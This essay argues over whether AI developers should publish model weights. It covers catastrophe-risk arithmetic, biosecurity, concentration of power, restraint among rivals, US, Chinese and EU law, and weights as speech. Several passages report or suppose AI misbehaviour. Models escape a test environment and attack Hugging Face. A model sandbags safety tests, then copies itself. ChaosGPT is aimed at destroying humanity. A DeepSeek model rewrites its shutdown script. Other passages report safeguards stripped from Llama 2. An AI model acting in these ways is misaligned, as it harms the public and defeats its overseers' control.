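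Other philosophers would set a lower bar. In *Gun Rights as Deontic Constraints*, Huemer (2019) replied to Nicholas Dixon and Jeff McMahan, who had argued that a gun ban doesn't violate the right of self-defence if it makes everyone safer overall. *Gun Control, the Right to Self-Defense, and Reasonable Beneficence to All* (2019) accepts his reply but concludes that the argument from self-defence probably fails anyway. On this account, a policy should be judged by each person's expected security given what the government knows, so it usually need only make people safer on average. People in special circumstances would get exceptions where a government could feasibly provide them. For AI, this might mean giving hospitals under attack vetted access to a closed model.

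Few people on either side of the gun debate think everyone should be allowed to own every kind of weapon. As Hugh LaFollette writes in *Gun Control*, the choice is about "who can own which guns, under what conditions." A country can allow hunting rifles, require a licence for pistols and ban rocket launchers. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't enforce conditions like these, and as models improve, publishing their weights becomes less like allowing hunting rifles and more like allowing rocket launchers.

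### What happens with ten million holders

The free-will argument is about individuals, and nearly everyone who downloads a model is harmless. The danger is that so many people download models that even a small harmful fraction matters.

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered an easy way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Only a few people would want to destroy a city, whether out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity, but he thinks hundreds of cities might be lost. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

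He hypothesises that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world has much stronger policing or global governance than it has now. He regards this as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubted that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warned about the downsides of relying too much on governance.

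Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, so the risk depends on how many people hold the model. Suppose that exactly one holder in a million belongs to the group, and that the model would give such a person a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe. A randomly chosen holder then has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing one. If each of *n* holders has a chance *p* and they act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With each holder's chance unchanged, that is about 1% for 100,000 holders and about 63% for ten million.

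The larger figure assumes that the holders' chances are independent, but they are not fully independent because everyone has the same model. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the model is no real help with a catastrophic attack, and a 10% chance that it helps enough to give each holder a one-in-a-million chance of causing one. The average risk per holder is still one in ten million, but the total risk from the model can't exceed 10%, however many people hold it.

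| Holders | One-in-ten-million chance each, independently | 10% chance that the model is dangerous to this degree |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 10 million | 63% | 10% |

The risk in the last column can never exceed 10%, because more downloads do not make a useless model useful. Developers therefore have a strong reason to find out before release which kind of model they have. The 63% also should not be read as a forecast.

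The same calculation applies to closed models. If a company's safeguards stop 99% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, each customer's chance of causing a catastrophe falls to one in a billion. Ten million customers then give a 1% chance of catastrophe, but a billion customers bring it back to 63%. A popular closed model therefore needs far better safeguards than a little-used one, though its developer can keep improving them.

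The calculation also weakens the gun parallel. Huemer accepts that people have no right to impose excessive risks on others, but argues that ordinary gun owners don't impose such risks. He roughly estimates that America has 2,000 gun owners for each gun death in a year. If each holder of the model has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a pandemic that kills 30 million people, which is Greenblatt's figure for COVID-19, the expected toll is three deaths per holder. Even a very trustworthy person would have trouble claiming a right to impose that much risk.

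Punishment can't solve the problem either. Mill's register works by making poisoners afraid of being caught, but Bostrom notes that some people would act even if they were certain to be caught. He also suggests that halving the number of such people might reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because for some technologies a single attacker would be enough.

Jeff Kaufman (2023) reluctantly came to a similar conclusion in *Public Weights?*. His colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had cheaply removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 and found that it would then answer questions about obtaining infectious 1918 flu. Kaufman thought this proved that safeguards were easy to remove, but not that the model was more help than the internet. The test's participants had only an hour, and no comparison group worked without a model. He guessed that such a group would do quite a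 bit worse, though a prediction market put the chance of that at only 17%.

He expected public models to become good enough within a few years to act as an "amoral virologist advisor" for anyone with a decent graphics card. He called the alternative, a world where everyone depends on a few cautious and heavily regulated organisations for AI, "a massive loss of potential". But unless someone invented safeguards that people couldn't easily remove, he saw no way to avoid this "non-free outcome" without accepting widespread destruction.

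The choice may be less stark than he feared. Filtering biology out of the training data has since worked in small models, and if a developer could do the same in large ones, people could keep most of what he wanted to preserve. His dilemma is just as hard for models whose developers haven't done this, and for any ability that filtering can't remove.

Publishing a catastrophic ability could greatly reduce people's liberty, which weakens the objection some supporters of open weights would raise, that Kaufman gives up on liberty too quickly. If anyone might be able to cause mass death with a home computer, a government that wants to prevent it has to watch everyone. Bostrom describes a system in which people wear tags with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers investigate. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 a person each year, governments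 could monitor the whole world for less than 1% of its economic output. He expects the public would support this after a few cities had been destroyed.

Bostrom doesn't say that such a system would be good overall. He warns that it could protect despots from rebellion, and quotes a concern that a surveillance system would be hard to dismantle once it existed. Restrictions on AI could outlast their reasons in the same way, since the agency that enforces them will have staff and a budget, and some companies will profit from the rules. That is a good reason to give restrictions an expiry date. But some restrictions affect far fewer people than others. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, rather than letting everyone buy a machine for making it. Requiring a handful of developers to keep a few models closed is a smaller loss of liberty than requiring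 everyone to wear a camera.

### When nobody decides to do harm

The free-will argument assumes that a model harms nobody until a person chooses to use it harmfully. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face contradicts this. OpenAI's staff chose to run a hacking test, but the models left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face without being told to.

Suppose a shop owner asks an open-weight agent to collect the money her customers owe her, and it breaks into a customer's bank account. She freely chose only to collect her debts. She may have been careless, but she did not knowingly do wrong, so the developer cannot blame the harm on a user's deliberate crime. The developer's responsibility therefore grows as models do more on their own, even if the free-will argument holds for tools that do only what their users intend.

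The ownership argument is also weaker if models sometimes act against their owners' wishes, because a right to do as one likes with one's property does not settle the objections of other people it could harm. Hartford's toaster toasts only when he wants it to, but such a model would be more like a tiger. The law in many places treats the keeper of a tiger much more strictly than the owner of a toaster, and may hold the keeper liable for an escape that no reasonable precaution would have prevented.

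A reader of Greenblatt's essay described how a published model could cause a much larger disaster. In this scenario, a capable model deliberately does badly on its developer's safety tests, and the developer concludes that it is harmless and publishes it. The model then spreads copies of itself without permission. This is speculation, but it exposes a weakness in any policy that relies on testing before release, because the tests are least reliable for the models that most need testing.

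Someone may also deliberately let a model act on its own to cause harm. In April 2023 an anonymous developer gave an AI agent called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity. The attempt failed, but it showed that someone was willing to try. The agent relied on OpenAI's closed models, so OpenAI could have cut off access by closing the developer's account, which nobody could have done if the agent had run on a published model.

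Sanfilippo argues that the first serious accident will probably happen inside a leading laboratory, which gives defenders of open weights a strong reply. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander adds that nobody yet knows how to align AI, so the closed companies don't have a safe technology that amateurs could ruin. If the companies solve alignment, he thinks their lead of about six months will give their aligned models time to warn people and prepare defences against less trustworthy open ones.

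This is convincing about where the first serious accident is likely to happen, but less so about what happens later. Alexander's six months help only if the companies notice the danger, tell people about it and use the time well. OpenAI took ten days to disclose that its models had broken into Hugging Face. A closed developer can at least shut down a misbehaving model on its own servers, if no copy has got out. If one owner of an open-weight model shuts down their copy, thousands of others can keep running theirs.

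For now, the risk of losing control is therefore a better argument for supervising closed laboratories than for restricting open ones. That could change when published models can survive and copy themselves without help, which is one of the points at which Greenblatt expects open release to become harmful. He might still favour publishing very capable models if researchers had largely solved alignment, depending on how much the models then raised the risk of biological weapons.

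### Abilities that appear after release

Unlike someone who buys a hammer, someone who downloads a model doesn't know even roughly what it will be able to do in ten years, because people keep finding new ways to use and train it.

Nesov (2024), in *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs*, warned that the "apparent helplessness" of open-weight models might be misleading. The strongest ones at the time, such as Meta's Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters, did not seem capable of dangerous thinking. But OpenAI had just shown with o1 that further training could teach a model of roughly that level to reason usefully through long problems. By February 2025, people could use about a thousand worked examples to teach an ordinary open-weight model to reason at length. Nobody knew how to do that when Meta published the Llama 3 model in July 2024, but the method worked on copies people already had.

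A better harness, the program that gives a model its tools and organises its work, can also bring out more of a model's ability without changing its weights. Vincenzo Iozzo's *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* compared open-weight models with Anthropic's Opus at finding security flaws. The open models did worse on the harder targets, but a good harness closed most of the gap. The best of them, GLM-5.1, matched Opus throughout. GLM-5.1 and GLM-5 had the same base model, so the difference between them came from later training.

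As Kaufman wrote in a comment on *Public Weights?*, a company that discovers such an ability only after publishing the model is "out of luck". This further weakens the free-will argument, because a developer may sincerely believe that it is leaving people a fairly harmless choice, and that choice may become much more dangerous after the developer can no longer intervene.

On its own, however, this objection would rule out every release, because no test can find an ability that nobody has yet learned to bring out. Old models also matter less as better ones appear. If somebody finds a way in 2029 to make GLM-5.3 twice as good at hacking, that will help attackers only if GLM-5.3 is then more useful to them than whatever else they can get, and defenders should have better tools by then too.

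A more reasonable policy is to leave a margin for later improvements. A developer could judge a model by how much it learned in pretraining as well as by what it can do now, since that knowledge stays in the weights while training methods and harnesses improve. The margin should be wider in biology than in computer security, because defences against biological viruses take longer to prepare.

### The argument from power

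The argument from power holds up best against these objections. It doesn't depend on users being good or suppliers being innocent, and its main concern becomes more serious as models become more capable. Control of a useful chatbot gives a company little power over its customers, but the company could rule them if it controlled the only system able to run an economy or win a war.

The privacy argument holds up too, and as small models improve, it will depend even less on publishing the largest ones.

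Sanfilippo, who blogs as antirez, objects that a few chief executives are making hard choices for all of humanity only because they have the chips and the money. He is less worried about governments, because many people have to agree before a government can do something terrible. More capable AI could weaken that safeguard, because a ruler whose machines can do the work of soldiers, censors and clerks needs far fewer people to agree.

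But publishing weights may spread power less than Howard hoped. Although anyone can have a copy of Kimi K3, a company with huge data centres can run far more copies at once. Howard also expected people with the full model to use it to build the next one. Alexander feared this in 2016, when OpenAI first planned to be open, because he thought anyone with an open model could become their own leading laboratory. He now thinks such people can use a model but not improve on it. They can retrain it for particular jobs, as Abliteration does, but training its successor is much harder.

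Publishing a model can also help oppressive governments. Another reader of Greenblatt's essay thought North Korea probably couldn't build a leading model itself, but might be able to retrain a published one to help it develop weapons. Greenblatt suggests, more speculatively, that open models might slow the largest companies by reducing their profits. That would limit the companies' power, but would fall well short of the equality Zuckerberg describes.

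Published weights reliably provide independence. People could get much of this independence from a good year-old model trained without the most dangerous biology data. They could fall back on it if a company closed their accounts, so the company would have less power to threaten them. The power argument is therefore a strong reason to ensure that capable open-weight models always exist, but a weaker reason to publish every new model as soon as it is ready.

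This answer gets weaker as the gap between old and new models grows. A lawyer with last year's model may do well enough against one with this year's, but someone with a clever chatbot would stand no chance against someone with a superintelligence. Alexander thinks people could remain free in that world without open weights, though he says the ways to do it are fewer and harder. For example, customers might have legal rights that companies couldn't override, or a public body might hold the golden share that Seger and her colleagues proposed.

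The choice then depends on which mistake people could still correct. While several companies compete and courts and elections still work, voters can later overturn a bad restriction, but nobody can undo a pandemic that a released model helped cause. If one company or government were about to gain a lead that nobody could challenge, keeping the weights closed could be as permanent as publishing them.

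## Whether holding back matters if others release, and who may decide

A developer may accept that its new model is too dangerous to publish and still see no point in holding it back, because it expects another company to publish one like it soon. The security writer Uren (2026) made the same kind of argument to governments in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calling the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". In an interview with Hall for *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that restricting American developers would stop malicious people elsewhere from getting similar capabilities.

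Whether they are right depends on what people can already download and how soon they will be able to download something better.

### What restraint buys

If an equally dangerous model is already public, withholding another protects almost nobody, because attackers will use the one they have. But this holds only if the two models are equal in the ways that matter to an attacker. A model with average overall scores could still be the best available at hacking, or do the same work on a much cheaper computer.

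DeepSeek built its release policy, published on 3 December 2026, around this comparison. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will compare each new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation and loss of control.

| The new model's level in an area of risk | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
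|---|---|
| Below the strongest open-weight model | Its standard procedures |
| Equal to or above that model, but below the leading closed ones | A risk analysis, measures to reduce the risk, tests without outside filters, and approval by its ethics committee |
| Equal to or above the leading closed models | The committee's approval and an analysis showing a margin of safety below critical thresholds |

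DeepSeek applies the extra checks even to a model that only matches the best public one, so it does not assume that a match makes release harmless. But the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed limits, and it has not promised to publish its full analysis for the most capable models, so outsiders will have trouble telling whether it has followed its own policy.

If rivals will publish an equal model within months, holding back gives defenders those months. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it couldn't sort its users by nationality. Z.AI published GLM-5.2 within days, which Lawfare called "the market's reply". This doesn't prove that holding back is futile, because GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models at hacking, and no open-weight model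 could build attacks about as well as April's Mythos Preview until GLM-5.3 came out at the end of August.

Uren's main example is a careless hacker in Addis Ababa who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker claimed to be doing authorised security tests, and the two models together flagged ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Uren thinks the same person could now do this with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model. This is a good argument that withholding one more model of that level would achieve nothing, but it applies poorly to a model that can find unknown flaws in a browser.

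In the same newsletter, Uren defends police operations against criminal networks, even though several of the networks were running again within six months. He argues that the disruption was worthwhile because criminals had to spend time and effort rebuilding. Delaying a dangerous model can be worthwhile for the same reason.

The length of the delay depends on how many other developers might publish. Suppose a company has a dangerous model ready today and four rivals could each publish an equal one. The rivals decide independently, and each has the same chance of publishing in any given month, with an average wait of 12 months. The average wait for the first of the four is 12 ÷ 4, or three months, so the company's restraint delays release by that long. If two rivals also hold back, the delay rises to six months. If three do, it rises to 12, and if all four do, nobody publishes such a model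 at all. Restraint that seems nearly useless when one company tries it alone therefore has a much larger effect when others join in.

In practice, developers influence one another's decisions, which strengthens the case for waiting. A company that publishes first puts pressure on its competitors to follow and gives them weights to build on. For example, Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model in June, built on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Lawfare. A developer that says others will publish anyway overlooks that its own release may lead them to publish sooner.

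When no equally capable model is expected to be released soon, holding back prevents the harm until one is. In biology this could take years, though a single careless developer could cut that short. Developers are poor judges of whether a rival is close behind, because they have a commercial reason to believe one is.

Some writers argue that the world would be less safe if the US held back open-weight models. Hedlin (2026) warns in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that China would then supply more dangerous models to every other country. Just Security likewise expects that shutting down American open-weight development would steer the world towards Chinese models without slowing China's progress. Hedlin wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet performance and safety standards.

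This is a good reason to publish safe models. Hospitals and start-ups might well choose a safer American model over a Chinese one if it worked equally well. Attackers would still choose whichever model helped them most, so publishing a dangerous American model would only give them another option.

### "Someone else would"

Philosophers discussed the excuse that someone else will do it anyway long before anyone applied it to AI. Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. A colleague offers him a job researching them and says that if George refuses, a much keener chemist will take it. Anyone who counts only the consequences will probably tell George to accept. Williams thought this reasoning left out the important fact that George himself would be doing work he abhors.

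A developer usually has a weaker excuse than George. If George refused the job, the keener chemist would take it and get more done, so his refusal would make things worse. A developer's refusal to release a model would at worst make no difference. The developer is in George's position only if releasing its model would keep people from using a more dangerous one, and attackers have no reason to switch to a less dangerous model.

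Accepting this excuse would also clear companies that deserve blame. Suppose three companies have equally dangerous models, and each releases its model because the other two are about to. Someone then uses one of the models to start a pandemic. Each company can truthfully say that holding back alone would not have prevented it. If that cleared them, nobody at the companies would be to blame for a pandemic that all three knowingly made possible.

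If others would release a similar model anyway, holding back does less good, and a developer may reasonably take that into account. But this doesn't shift the blame for the developer's own release onto them. The argument is also much weaker for the first developer to publish than for the fifth, because the first is relying on a prediction that others will release.

A developer that says it would hold back a model if its rivals did the same should support a rule that binds all of them. If it opposes every such rule, its rivals are probably not its real reason for publishing.

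### The proposed American bar

A government can stop a company within its borders from publishing weights, since the company has offices, staff and bank accounts. It has far less power over weights that a foreign company has already published.

After Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the Trump administration were again trying to keep American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence, and had drafted rules under its supply-chain powers. Security officials had considered a public warning, and the White House had considered letting American companies host the models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.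 Officials who feared the plans would slow innovation blocked all four, but some of those officials had since left.

In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any of these developers on the Entity List over accusations of distillation. Zhou saw the government moving towards narrower measures such as procurement bans.

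Amodei's objection that a ban on business use would miss the criminals is hard to answer. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* suggested that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. Such a ban would be easier to enforce against a bank, which has auditors, than against a hacker, so it would mostly restrict people who weren't going to attack anyone.

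A bar might still make sense for other reasons, such as a fear that Chinese developers have hidden backdoors in their models.

### What Beijing has said and done

Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, so China's government could do more than Washington to slow their release. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) has no doubt that the government can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. He infers that officials did not consider the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

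In a speech in July 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging "open source and openness". Webster points out that Xi also asked for security, controllability and better measures against loss of control, though many people took the speech as an endorsement of open weights. He thinks the government hasn't yet decided how to balance these aims. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might lead to a crackdown, but doubts that fear of dissidents will, because the authorities already watch the Chinese internet closely.

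The same month, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had discussed new export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI. Z.AI published GLM-5.3 the following month.

On 16 October, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Xie and Huang (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, for the state news agency Xinhua, that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology for using AI to find software flaws. A model like GLM-5.3 can find flaws and write attacks, so the controls could cover it if officials count a general-purpose model as one of these technologies.

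The draft is lenient toward open-source releases. The commerce ministry said such releases would get automatic licences and that the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites and apps.

Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement. China's Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) requires them to give the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price, details that don't suit a free file anyone can download. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, completed the registration for open release within a week, according to an account linked to state television, cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

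Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the flow of models, though it is not doing so. A licence is still required even if officials grant it automatically, and they could later stop doing so.

If China and the United States agreed on a common rule, the argument that someone else would release the strongest models anyway would be much weaker. Hedlin thinks such a deal would be easier if both countries had leading open-weight models, because each would give up something comparable. Otherwise, an American proposal might look like an attempt to cripple China's AI industry.

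### What the law requires of published weights

The European Union's AI Act allows developers to publish weights and exempts many openly licensed models from some paperwork, such as technical documentation for regulators. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of systemic-risk models must test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents, whether the weights are open or closed.

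The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties (European Commission, 2025). Özcan and colleagues note that the code puts more emphasis on safeguards and documentation before release because open-weight models are hard to monitor afterwards. The Commission can also ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but a developer that has published the weights could only take down its own copy.

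California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, counts letting other people copy and modify a model as deploying it, so publishing weights brings the same duties as opening a paid service. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. The legislature's 2025 version of the New York act would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law relies on disclosure. Neither law exempts open-weight models or lets the state block a release.

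Federal policy is looser. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open weights but not yet restrict them, though models were far weaker then. President Trump's order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for companies to submit models to the government before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models but not open ones. The White House does not plan to publish the framework's text, which reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

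The government therefore asks to see only the models whose developers could still fix a problem after release. A better position, published in Tech Policy Press, is that banning open models would be a terrible idea but their developers should still have to reduce the risks.

### Weights as speech

Americans who want to publish weights may have a constitutional argument against a law that stops them. The argument comes from a dispute in the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Posting the software online counted as exporting it.

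Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges ruled in his favour. They reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that the government's rules gave officials too much discretion to stop publication in advance. However, *Bernstein* is a weak precedent because the court withdrew the decision in order to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

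Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. Officials told him he could export the code in a printed book but needed a licence to put it online. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is a way of exchanging ideas about programming. The court sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the licensing rules were lawful.

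Open Future's *Code is speech, and speech is free* (2023) applies this reasoning to AI. It argues that models communicate ideas because they contain patterns and knowledge from their training data, and that restricting their publication interferes with free expression. In Europe, the argument relies on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

The encryption cases don't settle whether weights count as expression, because weights differ from source code in the respect that mattered most to the judges. A programmer can read Bernstein's program and learn how his method works, but nobody wrote the trillions of numbers in Kimi K3, and nobody can learn an idea by reading them. The judges in *Bernstein* also stressed that they were not declaring all software expressive. However, researchers do study weights to learn how models work, and a court might see publishing them as a way of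 sharing scientific results.

Winning that point might not be enough. In 2001 a third appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. A government could make the same argument for restricting a model that breaks into computers. It would have a better chance in court with a rule that included clear criteria, a short deadline and a right of appeal than with one that let an official refuse any release.

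Open Future itself accepts restrictions that are proportionate to the danger. It compared publishing a model to publishing a book on how to set up a life sciences laboratory, and in 2023 it could fairly call many fears about AI speculative. The comparison doesn't fit GLM-5.3, because that model has written working attacks on a browser, while a reader of the book would still have to do everything it describes.

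A ban on Chinese models raises a separate problem, because Americans have some right to receive information from abroad. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from other countries.

All of this limits what governments may do, but it doesn't give a developer a reason to publish. A newspaper often has the right to print plans for a bomb even when its editor should leave them out.

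### Controls that remain after release

Once a model's weights are public, governments and companies can still act on the websites that host them, their licence terms, the people liable for harm, and the computers that run the model.

Websites can remove a model, but this deters only casual users. Cloud companies can refuse to run versions without safeguards. Companies that run a model for others can also add their own filters, which seem to reduce unwanted behavior by the model itself as well as misuse. In a Concordia AI test reported by ChinaTechNews, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% with them.

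Licences offer limited control over how people use released models. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the model. DeepSeek uses the same licence for most of its models. Stricter terms, like Meta's, are hard to enforce.

Liability works mainly before release, by giving a developer that expects to pay for harm a reason to test more carefully. From 9 December 2026, new EU rules make manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective software, but exempt open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Lawyers will probably argue over whether releasing free weights counts as commercial activity when the company sells related services. Courts would also have to trace the injury to a particular model, which is often impossible, and no AI company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

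Governments could also hold liable the people who strip out safeguards, or the companies that host the modified models. People who strip out safeguards openly, as Abliteration does, are easier to find than the eventual attacker. But a host that is liable for everything its customers do might drop harmless models too.

Restricting computing power is the most promising of these controls for the largest models, because few people own enough of it to run them. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the US government issued rules requiring overseas data centres that serve companies in countries including China, Russia and Iran to identify their end users. The rules are meant to stop Chinese companies from training models on American chips that they can't legally buy. Amodei also prefers this approach. According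 to PPC Land, he expects that refusing to sell China advanced chips would hold back its strongest models directly but reduce misuse only indirectly.

Governments could use similar checks to extend Mill's register to people who rent servers. A cloud company can record who its customers are without reading their requests, so a dissident would lose less privacy than with a closed model. She might still not want her name on the list. Hedlin cites an estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's computing capacity, so American rules alone would cover most large data centres.

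Criminals can rent servers under false names or break into someone else's. The checks will also catch fewer people as small models improve, because anyone running a model on a laptop doesn't need to rent a server.
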